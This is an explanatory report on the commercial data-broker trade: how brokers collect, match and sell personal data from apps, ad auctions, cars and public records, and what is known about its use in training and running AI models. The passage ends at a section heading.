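# How the commercial data trade shapes what AI systems learn and infer about individuals

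## What is a data broker, and what does it know about a person?

A data broker is a business that collects and sells personal information about people it has no direct dealings with. Brokers buy records from shops, app makers and one another, copy others from public registers, match them to individuals and households, and sell the results to advertisers, banks, insurers and governments. *Vectors for Federal Access to Personal Data* (Bowman and Dwyer, 2026) cites a market-research estimate that the industry was worth more than $280 billion worldwide in 2024, though any such figure depends on who counts as a broker. California's public register alone lists more than 500 brokers, including General Motors, T-Mobile and LexisNexis, according to Bloomberg Law's *Data Brokers and Their Practices Unmasked* (2026).

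Brokers also use machine learning to make predictions about a person from scattered records. Their customers can use AI to analyze the data they buy, and some brokers now sell to developers of generative AI, which produces text and images. *Brokered data* is personal data that has passed through at least one broker, wherever it ends up.

### The legal definition and its edge

An influential American definition of a data broker comes from California's Delete Act of 2023. Under section 1798.99.80 of the California Civil Code, a data broker is a company that "knowingly collects and sells" to third parties the personal information of consumers with whom it has no direct relationship. The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registry* gives the example of a firm that buys a list of people who recently joined a dating app and sells it to a gym looking for members. The people on the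 list never dealt with the firm.

The definition therefore depends on what counts as a direct relationship. Under the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Data Broker Registration and Accessible Deletion Mechanism*, rules in force since January 2026, the consumer must have intentionally interacted with the business to buy, use or ask about its products. A shoe shop that records its customers' purchases, works out which of them are runners and sends those customers offers is profiling people, but it is not a broker. A firm that buys the shop's profiles and resells them is a broker, even though it holds the same data.

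A shop that buys facts about its customers from elsewhere and sells them on becomes a broker for that data, but not for the rest of its data. *California Privacy Protection Agency expands the definition of “data broker”*, by the law firm Kelley Drye, discusses an earlier version of the rule and says that direct relationships are not all-or-nothing. The words "on purpose" also matter, because a web page may carry cookies or tracking pixels, small pieces of code through which an outside company learns who visited. That company collects data straight from visitors who don't know it is there. Morrison Foerster's *Think You’re Not a Data Broker?* traces the wording of the rule to the regulator's wish to catch such companies.

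The Delete Act has large exemptions for data that federal credit-reporting law or financial, insurance or health privacy law already covers. They apply only "to the extent" of that coverage, so a credit bureau can be exempt for its credit reports but still count as a broker for its marketing lists. Other states define brokers differently, so the same company can be a broker in one state but not in another. According to the Centre for Information Policy Leadership's *Understanding Data Brokers* (2026), the Texas definition depends on whether the business collected the data directly from the person, while the Connecticut and Oregon definitions do not mention a direct relationship.

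US officials use a different term, *commercially available information*, or CAI. Bowman and Dwyer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil-liberties group, define it as data offered for sale, lease or licence to the general public or to government bodies. Much CAI comes from brokers, but some comes directly from apps or social media companies.

### Kinds of broker

Marketing brokers such as Acxiom and Epsilon build profiles of consumers and sell lists and scores that help companies decide whom to advertise to. They try to profile everyone, and Acxiom says it has profiles of roughly 95% of US adults (Lecher, 2026, *Data brokers have detailed files on you. Here’s what’s in them*).

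Location brokers sell records of where phones have been. Bowman and Dwyer name Venntel and Babel Street as examples. About 110 of the brokers on California's register told the state that they gather precise location. Identity brokers, including LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, assemble public records such as property deeds and licences. Customers can use these to establish who someone is and where that person lives now. One such service is skip tracing, which means finding people who have moved without leaving an address.

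Health brokers sell information about people's illnesses or their risk of illness. Bowman and Dwyer give the example of Optum, which sells risk profiles mostly to insurers. Datamasters, a Texas company, sold a cruder product: lists of people with particular conditions. In January 2026, California's regulator fined it $45,000 and banned it from selling Californians' personal information. Malwarebytes' *Data broker fined after selling Alzheimer’s patient info* (2026) reports that the company's database had 435,245 postal addresses for Alzheimer's patients and more than 2.3 million records of blind or visually impaired people. The data consisted only of names, postal and email addresses and phone numbers, but putting a name on a list of Alzheimer's patients makes it health information.

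These kinds of broker overlap considerably. A marketing broker may hold location coordinates, and a list of patients may go to advertisers, so the labels describe products better than they describe companies.

### The Acxiom files

Until recently, outsiders knew what was in brokers' files mainly from the brokers' own descriptions. New laws in a handful of states now give residents the right to see what a company holds on them. Few people use it (Acxiom counted 329 requests from Californians in 2025), so Consumer Reports asked volunteers to send requests to the largest brokers and pass on what came back. It shared the more than 100 files it collected with the newsrooms CalMatters and The Markup, which published the results in September 2026. The Markup's *Who’s buying your personal data* (2026) concentrates on Acxiom because of its size and because it sent back detailed answers. Consumer Reports'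 *Companies Make It Hard to Access Your Personal Data* found that a third of the brokers contacted failed to fulfil the requests.

Tracey Reed, a nonprofit worker in Oregon, received a 58-page file from Acxiom. It covered her supposed income, jobs and education over time, her online shopping and charitable giving, and the latitude and longitude of where she lived. Across the Acxiom files the reporters read, the company had made predictions in more than 3,000 categories. Some are typical of a marketing firm, such as the chance, on a scale up to 100, that a person will spend money at Nike or is in the market for a Tesla Cybertruck. Others cover drinking, body mass index, the likelihood of getting a mammogram, the ability to pay medical bills, and trouble affording food.

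The privacy experts the reporters consulted found the list of buyers more revealing than any of this. Oregon and Minnesota residents can demand the names of the companies that bought their data, whereas most laws entitle people only to categories such as "financial services". The files listed more than 100 buyers, including GEICO, State Farm, Citi, JPMorgan Chase, Janssen Pharmaceuticals and General Motors. Consumer Reports disclosed that its own membership arm uses information from Acxiom and other brokers to judge who might join.

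Volunteers who request their files are not a random sample of Americans. This matters little for the list of buyers or the range of categories, which are facts about Acxiom, but it matters more for the errors. Reed said that much of her file was wrong, and Lecher describes a report with six different guesses at one person's age. A researcher named Kloczko, who obtained hundreds of pages from Experian, Acxiom and LiveRamp for the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog, found mistakes about his ethnicity, finances and tastes. A marketer named Lowcock told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that wrong guesses about his health and habits might one day affect his premiums, and that advertisers were spending billions on audience lists "riddled with errors". Acxiom says it has quality controls to keep its data as accurate and complete as possible. The volunteers' accounts show that errors are easy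 to find, but they are not enough to estimate an error rate, and accuracy varies a lot with what the broker is trying to predict.

### Recorded facts and predictions

A file of this kind contains both records and a model's guesses. The records cover things that happened or are documented somewhere, such as a name, an address, a property deed, a purchase, or the last time a person logged in to a computer. Lecher puts the number of guesses in a typical file at more than a thousand. A record can be false because the source was wrong or the broker attached it to the wrong person, but it can be checked against a document or an event. A guess, such as a score of 70 for interest in the Army, has no comparable document or event to check it against.

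Acxiom's *U.S. Data Product Privacy Notices* (June 2026 version) give some idea of how purchase records become inferences about a person. The company collects retail purchases under people's names, product by product, and uses that detail internally, for instance to build audiences with models. It gives clients broader categories, such as "clothing" or "electronics". A client who buys a score probably never sees the purchases behind it, and so can't tell whether it is a good guess about any particular person.

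Predictions also make it harder to say what a broker knows. Acxiom states that its marketing products contain no information "identifying or revealing" a person's physical or mental health condition, yet the files had estimates of body mass index and of the chance of a mammogram. These can both be true if a guess about health does not count as revealing it. That reading suits the company, but it becomes less convincing as the guesses improve. Acxiom's notice also calls the data it holds "non-sensitive" in one passage, but elsewhere says its products may include race, ethnicity and religious affiliation, all of which California law classes as sensitive. When a California resident asks a broker to delete their data, the state's regulator generally requires the broker to delete the inferences it made from that data as well.

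A prediction can harm someone even if nobody looks at the facts behind it. In 2024 it emerged that General Motors had been selling its customers' driving data, without their explicit consent, to brokers who turned it into risk scores for car insurers. *Regulating Data Brokers in the Age of AI* (2026), a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), reports that the sales came to light after many owners saw their premiums rise or lost their cover. General Motors is also a buyer of Acxiom's files and a registered broker.

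### Fraud checks, identity checks and research

The same brief, which is critical of the industry, accepts that many uses of broker data are "beneficial or benign", such as public health research, fraud detection and identity verification. The industry uses the terms "risk mitigation", "due diligence" and "identity resolution", the last of which means deciding that records from different sources belong to one person or household. When somebody applies for a bank account, the bank can compare the name, address and date of birth on the form with a broker's records, and investigate further if they don't match. Acxiom also licenses a list of the Social Security numbers of dead Americans. Marketers use it to stop sending post to the bereaved, and financial institutions use it to confirm payments to beneficiaries.

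The Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank funded by a law firm and more than 85 member companies, argues from such cases that the law should consider the purpose of a sale and should not apply rules meant for consumer marketing to fraud prevention. That is a fair point about badly drafted statutes, but Bowman and Dwyer observe that a record often passes through several companies before it reaches a broker, and that a buyer may acquire it for one purpose and use it for another. A table that links names to addresses is as useful for finding someone who does not want to be found as it is for catching an impostor.

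### Three routes into AI

Here, a model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, from a handful in a simple scoring formula to many billions in a large language model. To train it, engineers run an example through the model, compare the output with the answer they want, adjust the numbers so that the next output comes closer, and repeat this with many more examples. A bill before the California Legislature defines training as exposing AI to data in order "to alter the relationship between inputs and outputs". Acxiom says it uses consumer surveys to build its propensity models, which estimate how likely a person is to do something. In the usual method, survey respondents supply the known answers, and the model learns which other facts about them go with each answer. It can then score millions of people who never took the survey.

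The word *inference* has different meanings in engineering and privacy law. Engineers use it for running a finished model on any new input, even when the output has nothing to do with a person. In privacy law, an inference is a conclusion about a person drawn from other data, and someone can make one without a computer. A broker's model does both when it produces a score for someone's body mass index. For clarity, this report uses *running* a model for the engineers' sense and keeps *inference* for the conclusion about the person.

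One way brokered data reaches AI systems is as training data. Acxiom says its information about individuals and households may be used to train new AI models, and 32 brokers on California's 2026 register sell to developers of generative AI. How those developers use the data is mostly unknown because, as Stanford HAI points out, nobody has to disclose it in any detail. A trained model can run without the records it was trained on, so deleting a record from the broker's database does not by itself undo its effect on the model.

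A customer can also feed brokered data to a model as input, without changing the model. An insurer does this when it runs a driver's record through a scoring model, and an agency would do it if it gave a language model a purchased file and asked for a summary of the person's habits. The model need not have been trained on that person's data. Bowman and Dwyer see the market moving quickly towards unstructured data, which has no fixed format. Language-processing software can now extract signals from such data, so more kinds of data are worth buying.

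The remaining route is joining, in which AI works out that separate records concern the same person. Bowman and Dwyer give the example of linking a device ID, the code advertisers use to recognise a phone, to a specific home address. If the phone spends most nights at one address and a property register lists the owner, joining the two records links the phone to a named person. Acxiom promises not to re-identify the de-identified data it uses to build its marketing models, but it sells identity resolution as a service and collects both mobile advertising IDs and property records.

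## How does personal data get from phones, cars and shops to brokers?

Acxiom collects mobile advertising IDs, which are codes that Apple's and Google's operating systems assign to phones. A user can reset the code, but until then every app that reads it gets the same one. A company that receives records with the same code from a weather app and a dating app can therefore tell that they came from the same phone. Since 2021, iPhone apps have had to ask the user's permission before reading the code.

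Much of the detailed evidence on how such records reach brokers comes from four cases that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection regulator, announced between January 2024 and January 2025. The cases concern X-Mode, Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel, Mobilewalla, and General Motors. All the companies settled, so no court tested the allegations, but the FTC quotes the companies' own emails, contracts and questionnaires. The data volumes are less certain because most are the brokers' own estimates or marketing claims.

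### Code inside apps

App developers often use ready-made code from other companies, called software development kits (SDKs), for advertising, maps or crash reports. The phone treats an SDK as part of the app, so if the user lets the app access the phone's location, the SDK can access it too and send it directly to the SDK owner's servers.

X-Mode, a location broker in Virginia, got most of its data through its SDK, code that developers build into their apps. According to the FTC's *In the Matter of X-Mode Social, Inc. and Outlogic, LLC*, X-Mode promised developers income for every phone that let the code collect location, and more than 300 apps included the SDK, among them games, fitness trackers and religious apps. The company also bought data from other brokers and ran two apps of its own, including Drunk Mode. In total, it collected more than 10 billion location points a day. It advertised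 that 70% of them were accurate to within 20 metres, which is often enough to identify a building but not a flat inside it.

In *A large-scale dataset of Android applications and their SDK dependencies*, Gori Savellini, Squartini and Riccaboni (2026) searched the compiled code of 99,722 apps, randomly sampled from an archive of Google Play, for the names of known trackers. They found at least one tracking SDK in 71,507 of the apps (72%), and those apps had three on average. Google owned ten of the 246 SDKs they found, and Meta owned nine.

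This count doesn't measure how many apps send data to brokers. Some of the SDKs mainly report crashes, code in an app may never run, and the count includes apps in which only an old version had a tracker. But the search also misses code that a developer has disguised or that the app downloads later.

*What's on Your Mind?* (2026) examined 25 mental health apps and found tracking SDKs in every one, with 127 instances from 36 trackers. Of the 20 apps that the researchers could use in full, four assured users that what they typed was private. Youper, for example, described conversations as "private and safe". The researchers found that many of these assurances did not match what the apps did with data.

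### The advertising auction

An app can also sell its advertising slots through real-time bidding, an automatic auction that takes a fraction of a second. When someone opens the app, an SDK collects data about the person and the phone and passes it to an exchange, the company that runs the auction. On a web page, a cookie or similar code does this. The exchange sends the data in a message called a bid request to many bidders, which buy slots for advertisers. Each bidder's computer works out what the slot is worth and sends back a price. The winner's advertisement then appears.

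IAB Tech Lab, an advertising-industry standards body, publishes a widely used format for these messages, OpenRTB. Version 2.6 has room for the following, among much else:

| Part of the bid request | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| App or website | The app's name, store ID and category, or the web page's address, the page the visitor came from and the search words that led there |
| Device | Advertising ID, IP address, make and model, operating system, screen size, mobile carrier, language, type of connection, and "do not track" and "limit ad tracking" flags |
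| Location | Latitude and longitude, their accuracy in metres, the seconds since the phone measured them, city, postcode and time offset |
| User | The exchange's ID and the bidder's own ID for the person, interests, home location, audience segments from outside data companies and, where European privacy law applies, a record of consent choices |

Most of these fields are optional, so a request may contain only a few. IAB Tech Lab has marked the year-of-birth and gender fields for retirement, but a data company can still put an age group into the segments.

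Losing bidders receive this data because they need it to decide what to bid. An advertiser that wants to reach people near its shops can't price a slot without knowing where the phone is, so the exchange has to send the data before anyone has won. Websites have also increased the number of copies of the data sent out. *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) describes how publishers moved to "header bidding", in which a page requests bids from many exchanges at once instead of one after another.

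Once a bidder has its copy of the bid request, the exchange relies mostly on contract terms to limit how the data is used. Google's *OpenRTB Integration*, a guide for bidders, allows them to build user profiles from a request only if they win that auction and the publisher permits it. Google can also shorten or remove the IP address before sending the request, which protects people better than a contract term because the bidder never receives the removed data. An FTC blog post reports experts' warnings that few if any technical controls prevent losing bidders from keeping the data they do receive.

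The FTC's *Mobilewalla Complaint* alleges that Mobilewalla, a broker in Georgia, bid in ad auctions for its clients and stored the bid requests even when it lost, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. Mobilewalla estimated that about 60% of its consumer data from January 2018 to June 2020 came from these auctions. It counted 77 million advertising IDs with a location attached in 2018, 273 million in 2019 and 269 million in 2020. The FTC gives a total of more than 500 million unique IDs, which is less than the sum of the three years, presumably because many phones appear in more than one. Including IDs without a location, Mobilewalla collected more than 2 billion. One person can account for several of these, since resetting the advertising ID or buying a new phone creates another.

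Nobody outside the industry knows how many other bidders do the same. Two privacy groups, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, complained to the FTC in January 2025 that Google's auctions expose Americans' data to foreign adversaries. They said Google's system is on 35.4 million websites and in 91% of Android apps, according to PPC Land's *Google faces security complaint over real time bidding data practices*. The 91% figure is higher than the share of apps in which Gori Savellini and colleagues found any tracking SDK, so the two counts probably cover different sets of apps.

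### Connected cars

Cars with their own mobile connection can send data without a phone. The FTC's *In the Matter of General Motors LLC* describes two programs that ran in cars with OnStar, General Motors' connection service.

One of them, which the FTC calls Task A, recorded the car's location, speed and direction every three seconds once the ignition came on. General Motors first used the data internally. It later extended the program from about 500,000 vehicles to about nine million because a contract with a buyer required that many. From 2018 it licensed the data to Wejo, a British company that traded in car data, and, after Wejo went bankrupt, to Jacobs, an American engineering consultancy. With General Motors' approval, both companies licensed the data to others for planning roads, measuring outdoor advertising and choosing sites for shops. For a time, the buyers could also learn which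 radio station was playing.

The contracts asked for coordinates to six decimal places, which specify a position to within about 11 centimetres. Ordinary satellite positioning is only accurate to a few metres, so the FTC overstates the data's accuracy when it cites the 11-centimetre figure. Even so, the FTC could follow one car as it circled a hospital's parking garage.

Task B recorded hard braking, hard acceleration, speeds above 80 miles per hour and seat belt use. General Motors sold this data to Verisk under a 2016 contract and to LexisNexis under a 2019 contract. Both companies compile reports that insurers use, and these sales led to the higher premiums and lost cover that came to light in 2024. LexisNexis listed the date and time of every recorded event, typically over six months.

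Task B ran only in the cars of drivers who had enrolled in Smart Driver, but many of them did not know they had enrolled. At the dealership, one screen offered Smart Driver together with maintenance alerts, with a single button to accept both. General Motors presented Smart Driver as a way for people to assess their own driving and earn badges, and did not mention selling the results. The company stopped supplying Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024 and closed Smart Driver that June. The FTC's final order of January 2026 bans it from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years.

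### Shops, public registers and web pages

A shop's till records the purchases but not the customer's name. The customer usually supplies that by showing a loyalty card, asking for a receipt by email or having something delivered. The shop can then pass on the purchases under that name. The customer may have agreed to this in the terms of the loyalty scheme.

Nobody asks people to agree before their details appear in public records. Land registries and licensing offices publish these records because the law requires it. Mobilewalla bought land parcel data, which shows the boundaries of each property and so which building a pair of coordinates falls in.

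Scraping means using a program to open web pages one after another and copy their contents into a database. Someone who puts their job history on a networking site has an agreement with the site, but not with whoever scrapes it. Records from shops, registers and web pages often include a name, so brokers can use them to put names to records that have only an advertising ID.

### How brokers match records

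The most reliable way to join two records is to find the same code in both, such as an advertising ID or a *hash* of an email address. A hash is a string of letters and numbers that a fixed formula produces from the address. The same address always produces the same string, so two companies can find the customers they have in common without showing each other any addresses. Hashing hides less than it seems to, because anyone with a list of email addresses can hash them all and look for matches. Mobilewalla bought hashed emails and hashed phone numbers attached to advertising IDs, as well as phone numbers in plain text.

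According to the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc. and Venntel, Inc*, Gravy Analytics claims that a company that compares its customer list with Gravy's database finds 60% of its customers there. Gravy suggested that one retailer use such a match to learn which of its online shoppers also visited its stores.

When two records have no code in common, the broker estimates whether they belong together, a process called probabilistic matching. Night-time location is one of the best clues. Venntel told potential customers that it had used 90 days of tracking to work out one phone user's workplace and "bed down location". IP addresses also help, since devices that use the same home internet connection night after night probably belong to one household.

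Suppose a broker wants to know which of a million phones belongs to the owner of a certain laptop. (The numbers are invented.) On a given evening, the right phone has an 80% chance of sharing the laptop's IP address, and any other phone has a 0.1% chance. The right phone also has a 90% chance of spending the night within 20 metres of the laptop owner's delivery address, compared with 0.05% for any other phone. About 1,000 wrong phones will match the IP address, and on average 0.5 of them will also match the delivery address. The right phone will match both 72% of the time. A phone that matches both therefore has a probability of about 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.5), or 59%, of being the right one.

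The true figure would be lower because this calculation treats the two clues as independent, and the laptop owner's husband would match both as easily as she does. Matching devices to a household is much easier than matching them to one person in it. More nights of data help brokers distinguish residents from neighbours and visitors, which gives them a reason to keep old records. In March 2020, Mobilewalla's chief executive wrote that the company found home addresses more accurately than its competitors because it could store longer periods of data cheaply.

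### From a weather app to a list of heart patients

A hypothetical woman in Columbus, Ohio, installs a free weather app. What happens to her data follows practices the FTC describes.

A weather app asks a user for her location, and she agrees because she wants a local forecast. The data broker X-Mode advised developers to ask at such moments, when people are trying to do something that clearly needs location. It also supplied wording for the notice, which told users that their data would go to third parties for "ad personalization and location-based analytics" but didn't mention that X-Mode's customers included government contractors. The user's phone records that she allowed location access. If it is an Android phone from those years and she has turned off personalised advertising, it also attaches a flag to the data to mark that choice.

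The SDK then sends her advertising ID, coordinates and the flag to the broker, and she sees no sign of it. The flag is the only record of her own choice that reaches the broker. From June 2018 to July 2020, X-Mode in many instances gave customers the data of people who had set it. X-Mode also tracked what apps told their users, and often kept using data from apps whose notices it found inadequate.

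Next the broker sells her records to a reseller that combines data from many suppliers. One such reseller, Gravy Analytics, claimed to handle 17 billion signals a day from about a billion phones. Nobody tells the woman about the sale. The reseller doesn't get her consent itself, but relies on the supplier's assurance, in a contract or a questionnaire, that she agreed. One supplier told Gravy that users had agreed to the transfer of their data to "named 3rd-parties". Gravy knew it was not one of them, but used the data anyway and passed it to Venntel, which sells to government customers. Another supplier sent a sample of its consent screen, which opened with "Let's get you some cash" and asked for location to show nearby offers.

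Some suppliers to the data broker Mobilewalla collected data from thousands of apps. Mobilewalla typically checked the notices of three to five of those apps, once, before signing the contract. A prospective client noticed that one app had not listed Mobilewalla as a recipient and asked for a correction. A Mobilewalla employee replied that the deal was "dead" if the client wanted specific consents from US consumers.

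The reseller, or one of its customers, now plots the woman's evening locations on a map. The points cluster around a house, and the property register lists the owner's name. If she rents, that name will be her landlord's, and finding hers takes another file, such as a shop's delivery list. She did not consent to any of this when she agreed to get a weather forecast, and the property register has no record of consent to pass on.

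Finally, a broker sorts her advertising ID into segments, which are lists of IDs that supposedly have something in common. Gravy offered more than 1,100 segments, from "Early Risers" to "New Parents/Expecting", and claimed to have put more than 250 million IDs into at least one. A buyer can use a segment to advertise to her without knowing her name, or find her name through a service that matches advertising IDs to people. The permission attached to the list is now a licence that restricts how the buyer may use it. At least two of X-Mode's customers broke such terms by reselling its location data, and X-Mode did not know everyone who ended up with it.

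Outlogic, X-Mode's successor, said it disagreed with the FTC's "implications", according to MediaPost's *FTC Prohibits Data Broker From Selling Sensitive Location Information*, but it accepted an order requiring it, among other things, to check that its suppliers had obtained people's consent. One of the audience segments in the case was for a clinical research company that wanted people in the Columbus area who had visited a heart, hormone or digestive specialist and a pharmacy or drugstore. According to the FTC's *X-Mode Social, Inc.; Public Comment* (2024), coming within 200 metres of the premises counted as a visit. The woman with the weather app could therefore have been included if she had eaten lunch next door to a cardiologist and then bought shampoo at a drugstore.

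## Which AI systems are trained on brokered data?

The clearest examples are the brokers' own scoring models, because companies such as Acxiom publicly describe how they build them. There is much less evidence about chatbots and image generators. Since January 2026, brokers that register in California have had to state whether they sold data to developers of generative AI, and 32 said they had. They did not have to say whether the data was used in a model, or which one.

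There are three kinds of evidence: disclosures that companies are legally required to make, developers' documentation of their own models, and outsiders' inferences from advertisements, contracts or the contents of a dataset. The legally required disclosures aren't always the most informative. A broker can be fined for a false answer, but the question may be too broad for the answer to reveal much, whereas a developer at least knows what data it used.

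### California's question about generative AI

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 361* (2025) added the question to the annual registration form, where brokers must answer yes or no for the past year. The bill defines a generative AI system as one that can produce synthetic content, such as text or images, resembling its training data. A developer is anyone who "designs, codes, produces, or substantially modifies" such a system, so a company that adapts somebody else's model can count as one.

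An earlier version, with committee amendments, would have covered sales to the developer of any AI system or model, according to a 2025 California Assembly analysis. The final wording leaves out companies that build only predictive models, such as credit or insurance scores. This is a large gap because a broker's file, which holds thousands of facts about one person, is better suited to predicting what that person will do than to teaching a model to write.

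On 24 March 2026, California published data brokers' first answers on whether they had sold data to generative AI developers, covering sales made in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Reveals Brokers Selling Data to AI Firms and Overseas* (2026). Stanford HAI counted 32 brokers that said yes. The state's regulator, now called CalPrivacy, had 566 registered brokers on 20 March, according to its March presentation, *DROP Update*, so about 6% of brokers reported such a sale.

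This share is surprisingly small for such a wide definition. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all develop generative AI, so on a literal reading, a broker that sold any of them a marketing list in 2025 should have answered yes. Perhaps few brokers deal with these companies. But some may have thought the question covered only training data, or may not know what their customers build.

### Who said yes

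The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), one of the groups that complained about Google's auctions, copied out part of the registry in EPIC's *The Data Brokers Selling US Data to Foreign Actors, According to California* (2026). It was interested in the 33 brokers that reported sales to "foreign actors", meaning governments or companies in China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. Nine of the 33 also reported sales to generative AI developers:

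| Broker | Main business | Data reported besides contact details and device IDs | Also reported sales to federal, state and law enforcement bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brandwatch (registered as Crimson Hexagon) | Social media monitoring | None | Yes |
| Clay Labs | Contact data for sales teams | Account logins | No |
| MaxMind | Estimating where IP addresses are | None | Yes |
| Meltwater | News and social media monitoring | Gender identity | Yes |
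| Moody's | Credit ratings and company data | None | Yes |
| PitchBook | Data on private companies and their investors | Gender identity | Yes |
| Similarweb | Estimates of website and app traffic | Government ID numbers, citizenship, gender identity | No |
| Socialgist (registered as Effyis) | Feeds of blog and forum posts | None | No |
| Warmly | Identifying visitors to companies' websites | None | No |

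Most of these firms deal in data about people's work or what they post online. None of the nine reported collecting precise location. EPIC chose them for their foreign sales, which probably favours business-information firms with customers around the world, so the other 23 brokers that said yes could be quite different.

Socialgist's entry shows no data, not even the contact details and device IDs that the other 32 reported. Socialgist sells what people write, but the form has no box for that. A broker that collects neither contact details nor device IDs must instead tell the regulator which types of personal information it collects most often, but the law keeps that answer off the public website.

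### What a sale to an AI developer proves

The entries don't give the buyer's name, the number of people whose records were sold, the fields in those records or the purpose of the sale. The purpose matters most, because an AI company might subscribe to PitchBook to find investors, or to Clay to find potential customers for its software. On a literal reading, either subscription calls for a yes, even though the company never uses the data in a model.

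The developer may also want the data as input to a finished model. Since July 2025, for example, customers of Anthropic's Claude for Financial Services have been able to query PitchBook's database through the chatbot. It is unclear whether this counts as sharing data with the developer. If it does, a yes answer doesn't necessarily mean that a model was trained on the data.

CalPrivacy's guidance, *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), describes an imaginary startup, "designing the fastest chatbot on the market", that buys data from a location broker for use with a retail tool. The guidance raises the question of whether the startup qualifies as a generative AI developer but leaves brokers to work out such cases themselves. It also doesn't specify whether the startup trains its chatbot on the data or only looks things up in it.

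Developers' own documents mostly don't establish whether their models are trained on brokered data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025), a report published with the models, lists "non-public data from third parties" among the training sources. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (2025) says the training data includes information that the company gets through partnerships with third parties. Either description could refer to a newspaper archive as easily as to a broker's file, so the use of brokered data remains an inference.

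Privacy policies are also a poor guide. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected policies and related documents from 11 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. They found that the policies were about 54% longer than those for traditional software and "highly vague". They measured vagueness by counting adjectives and adverbs from a published list of words that blur a sentence's meaning. Vague wording makes it harder to tell from a policy whether a company buys data from brokers, but it doesn't imply that the company is hiding purchases.

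### Wrong and missing answers

EPIC published its list of 33 brokers on 25 March 2026. By the morning of 27 March, seven of them had written to say that they did not sell to foreign actors and that their entries were wrong. One of the seven, Media.net, also said that it did not collect precise location data, although its entry listed it as doing so.

If the seven are right, at least 21% of the yes answers on foreign sales were false, and the share could be higher because nobody has checked the other 26. But a broker that had sold data to a Chinese company would have a motive to call its entry a mistake, since federal law restricts such sales. EPIC points out that brokers could just as easily have wrongly answered no.

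Two of the seven, Clay Labs and Warmly, are also among the nine that reported sales to generative AI developers. EPIC's update mentions no complaint from either about that answer, but selling to an AI company is less embarrassing than selling to a foreign adversary, so a broker that ticked the AI box by accident has less reason to correct it publicly. A company that answered one question incorrectly may well have done the same on the other, so the count of 32 is best treated as a rough figure.

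In September 2026 CalPrivacy said that it had seen brokers file incorrect information and that it would treat honest mistakes the same as deliberate ones. The fine is $200 for each day an entry remains incorrect, or $73,000 for a full year. The regulator has already brought several cases over reporting errors, according to CalPrivacy's *Enforcement Advisory Targets Incorrect Information in Data Broker Registration* (2026), but none of the recent cases it lists is about the AI question. A $73,000 fine would hardly deter a company the size of Moody's, but it might make a small broker fill in the form more carefully.

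Earlier editions of the registry show why blank or negative answers should be interpreted carefully. *Privacy Without Remedy* (Gueorguieva, King and colleagues, 2026) compared brokers' privacy policies with the 2025 registry. When a broker left out the number of privacy requests it had received, the regulator's system entered a zero. The researchers could not tell brokers that had received no requests from brokers that had not answered, so they had to check all 522 brokers' privacy policies by hand.

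Some brokers are missing from California's registry altogether. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (2025), an advocacy group, sent the state's regulator a list of 291 companies that had at some point registered as brokers in some state but were not in California's registry. A few may have closed or may hold no data on Californians. But Michael Macko, the regulator's head of enforcement, told a board meeting in May 2026 that he was "not convinced" that every broker that should have registered had done so, according to Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Ratchets Up Probes Into Data Brokers* (2026).

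The registry also doesn't cover sales before 2025. Brokers first answered the AI question for CalPrivacy's *California Data Broker Registry* in January 2026, and only for the previous calendar year. If a developer bought a file in 2023 and trained a model on it, the registry would not show that sale, even if people still use the model.

### Scores for shoppers and drivers

The developer of a predictive model is often the broker itself. Acxiom's account of its propensity models, together with the scores in the volunteers' files, is good evidence that the models exist and use brokered data. It is much weaker evidence that they work, because a company's description of its method doesn't show how often the predictions are right.

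Gueorguieva and colleagues note that brokers build consumer scores from both actual and inferred data, and that some brokers offer more than 10,000 types of data. An inference by one model can therefore become an input to another. Suppose a model wrongly classifies a renter as a homeowner. A second model, which estimates who will buy home insurance, takes that label as fact and gives her a high score. If a broker trains the second model on many such errors, they also distort what it learns about actual homeowners.

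It is well established that Verisk and LexisNexis used General Motors' driving data in insurance scoring products, but that does not establish that they trained a model on it. Sales of the data led to a civil penalty of $12.75 million in California.

A company has to match drivers' past braking records to their later insurance claims to train such a score, but it needs only the braking records to score a new driver. General Motors' data could have been used for both training and scoring, or only for scoring. A driver whose premium goes up won't notice the difference, but it matters if the data is deleted, because deletion doesn't by itself undo training.

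### Card payments and phone location

The payments company Stripe has a well-documented model trained on card payments, but it didn't buy the data from a broker. It gets the records by handling payments for shops. Many of the shoppers have never heard of Stripe, so from their side it looks much like a broker. Stripe announced the model in 2025, after training it on tens of billions of transactions, and uses it to catch fraud. It reported that the model raised its detection of card-testing attacks on large businesses, in which criminals try out stolen card numbers with small payments, from 59% to 97%.

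*YJMob100K* (Yabe, Tsubouchi and colleagues, 2024), one of the better-known public datasets of phone movements, covers 100,000 people in a Japanese city over 75 days. Research teams have used it to train models that predict where a person will go next. Yahoo Japan collected the data from users of its own apps. To protect those users, the researchers gave each position only as a square 500 metres across and each time only to the nearest half hour.

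In *Mobility network models of COVID-19 explain inequities and inform reopening*, Chang, Pierson and colleagues (2021) used phone data from the location data broker SafeGraph to estimate the hourly movements of 98 million people in ten American metropolitan areas. They then modelled how infections spread between neighbourhoods and places such as restaurants and gyms. The model had only three free parameters (adjustable numbers) for each metropolitan area, which the researchers fitted to case counts. SafeGraph supplied counts of visits rather than individual tracks, so the researchers never had a record of one person's movements.

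Academics publish their sources because journals and other researchers expect it. A hedge fund or retailer that trains a model on bought card records has no such reason to disclose them and may regard the purchase as a trade secret. The published examples therefore probably over-represent public-interest research and companies that use their own customers' data, so they are a poor basis for estimating how common training on brokered records is.

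### Data licensed for training

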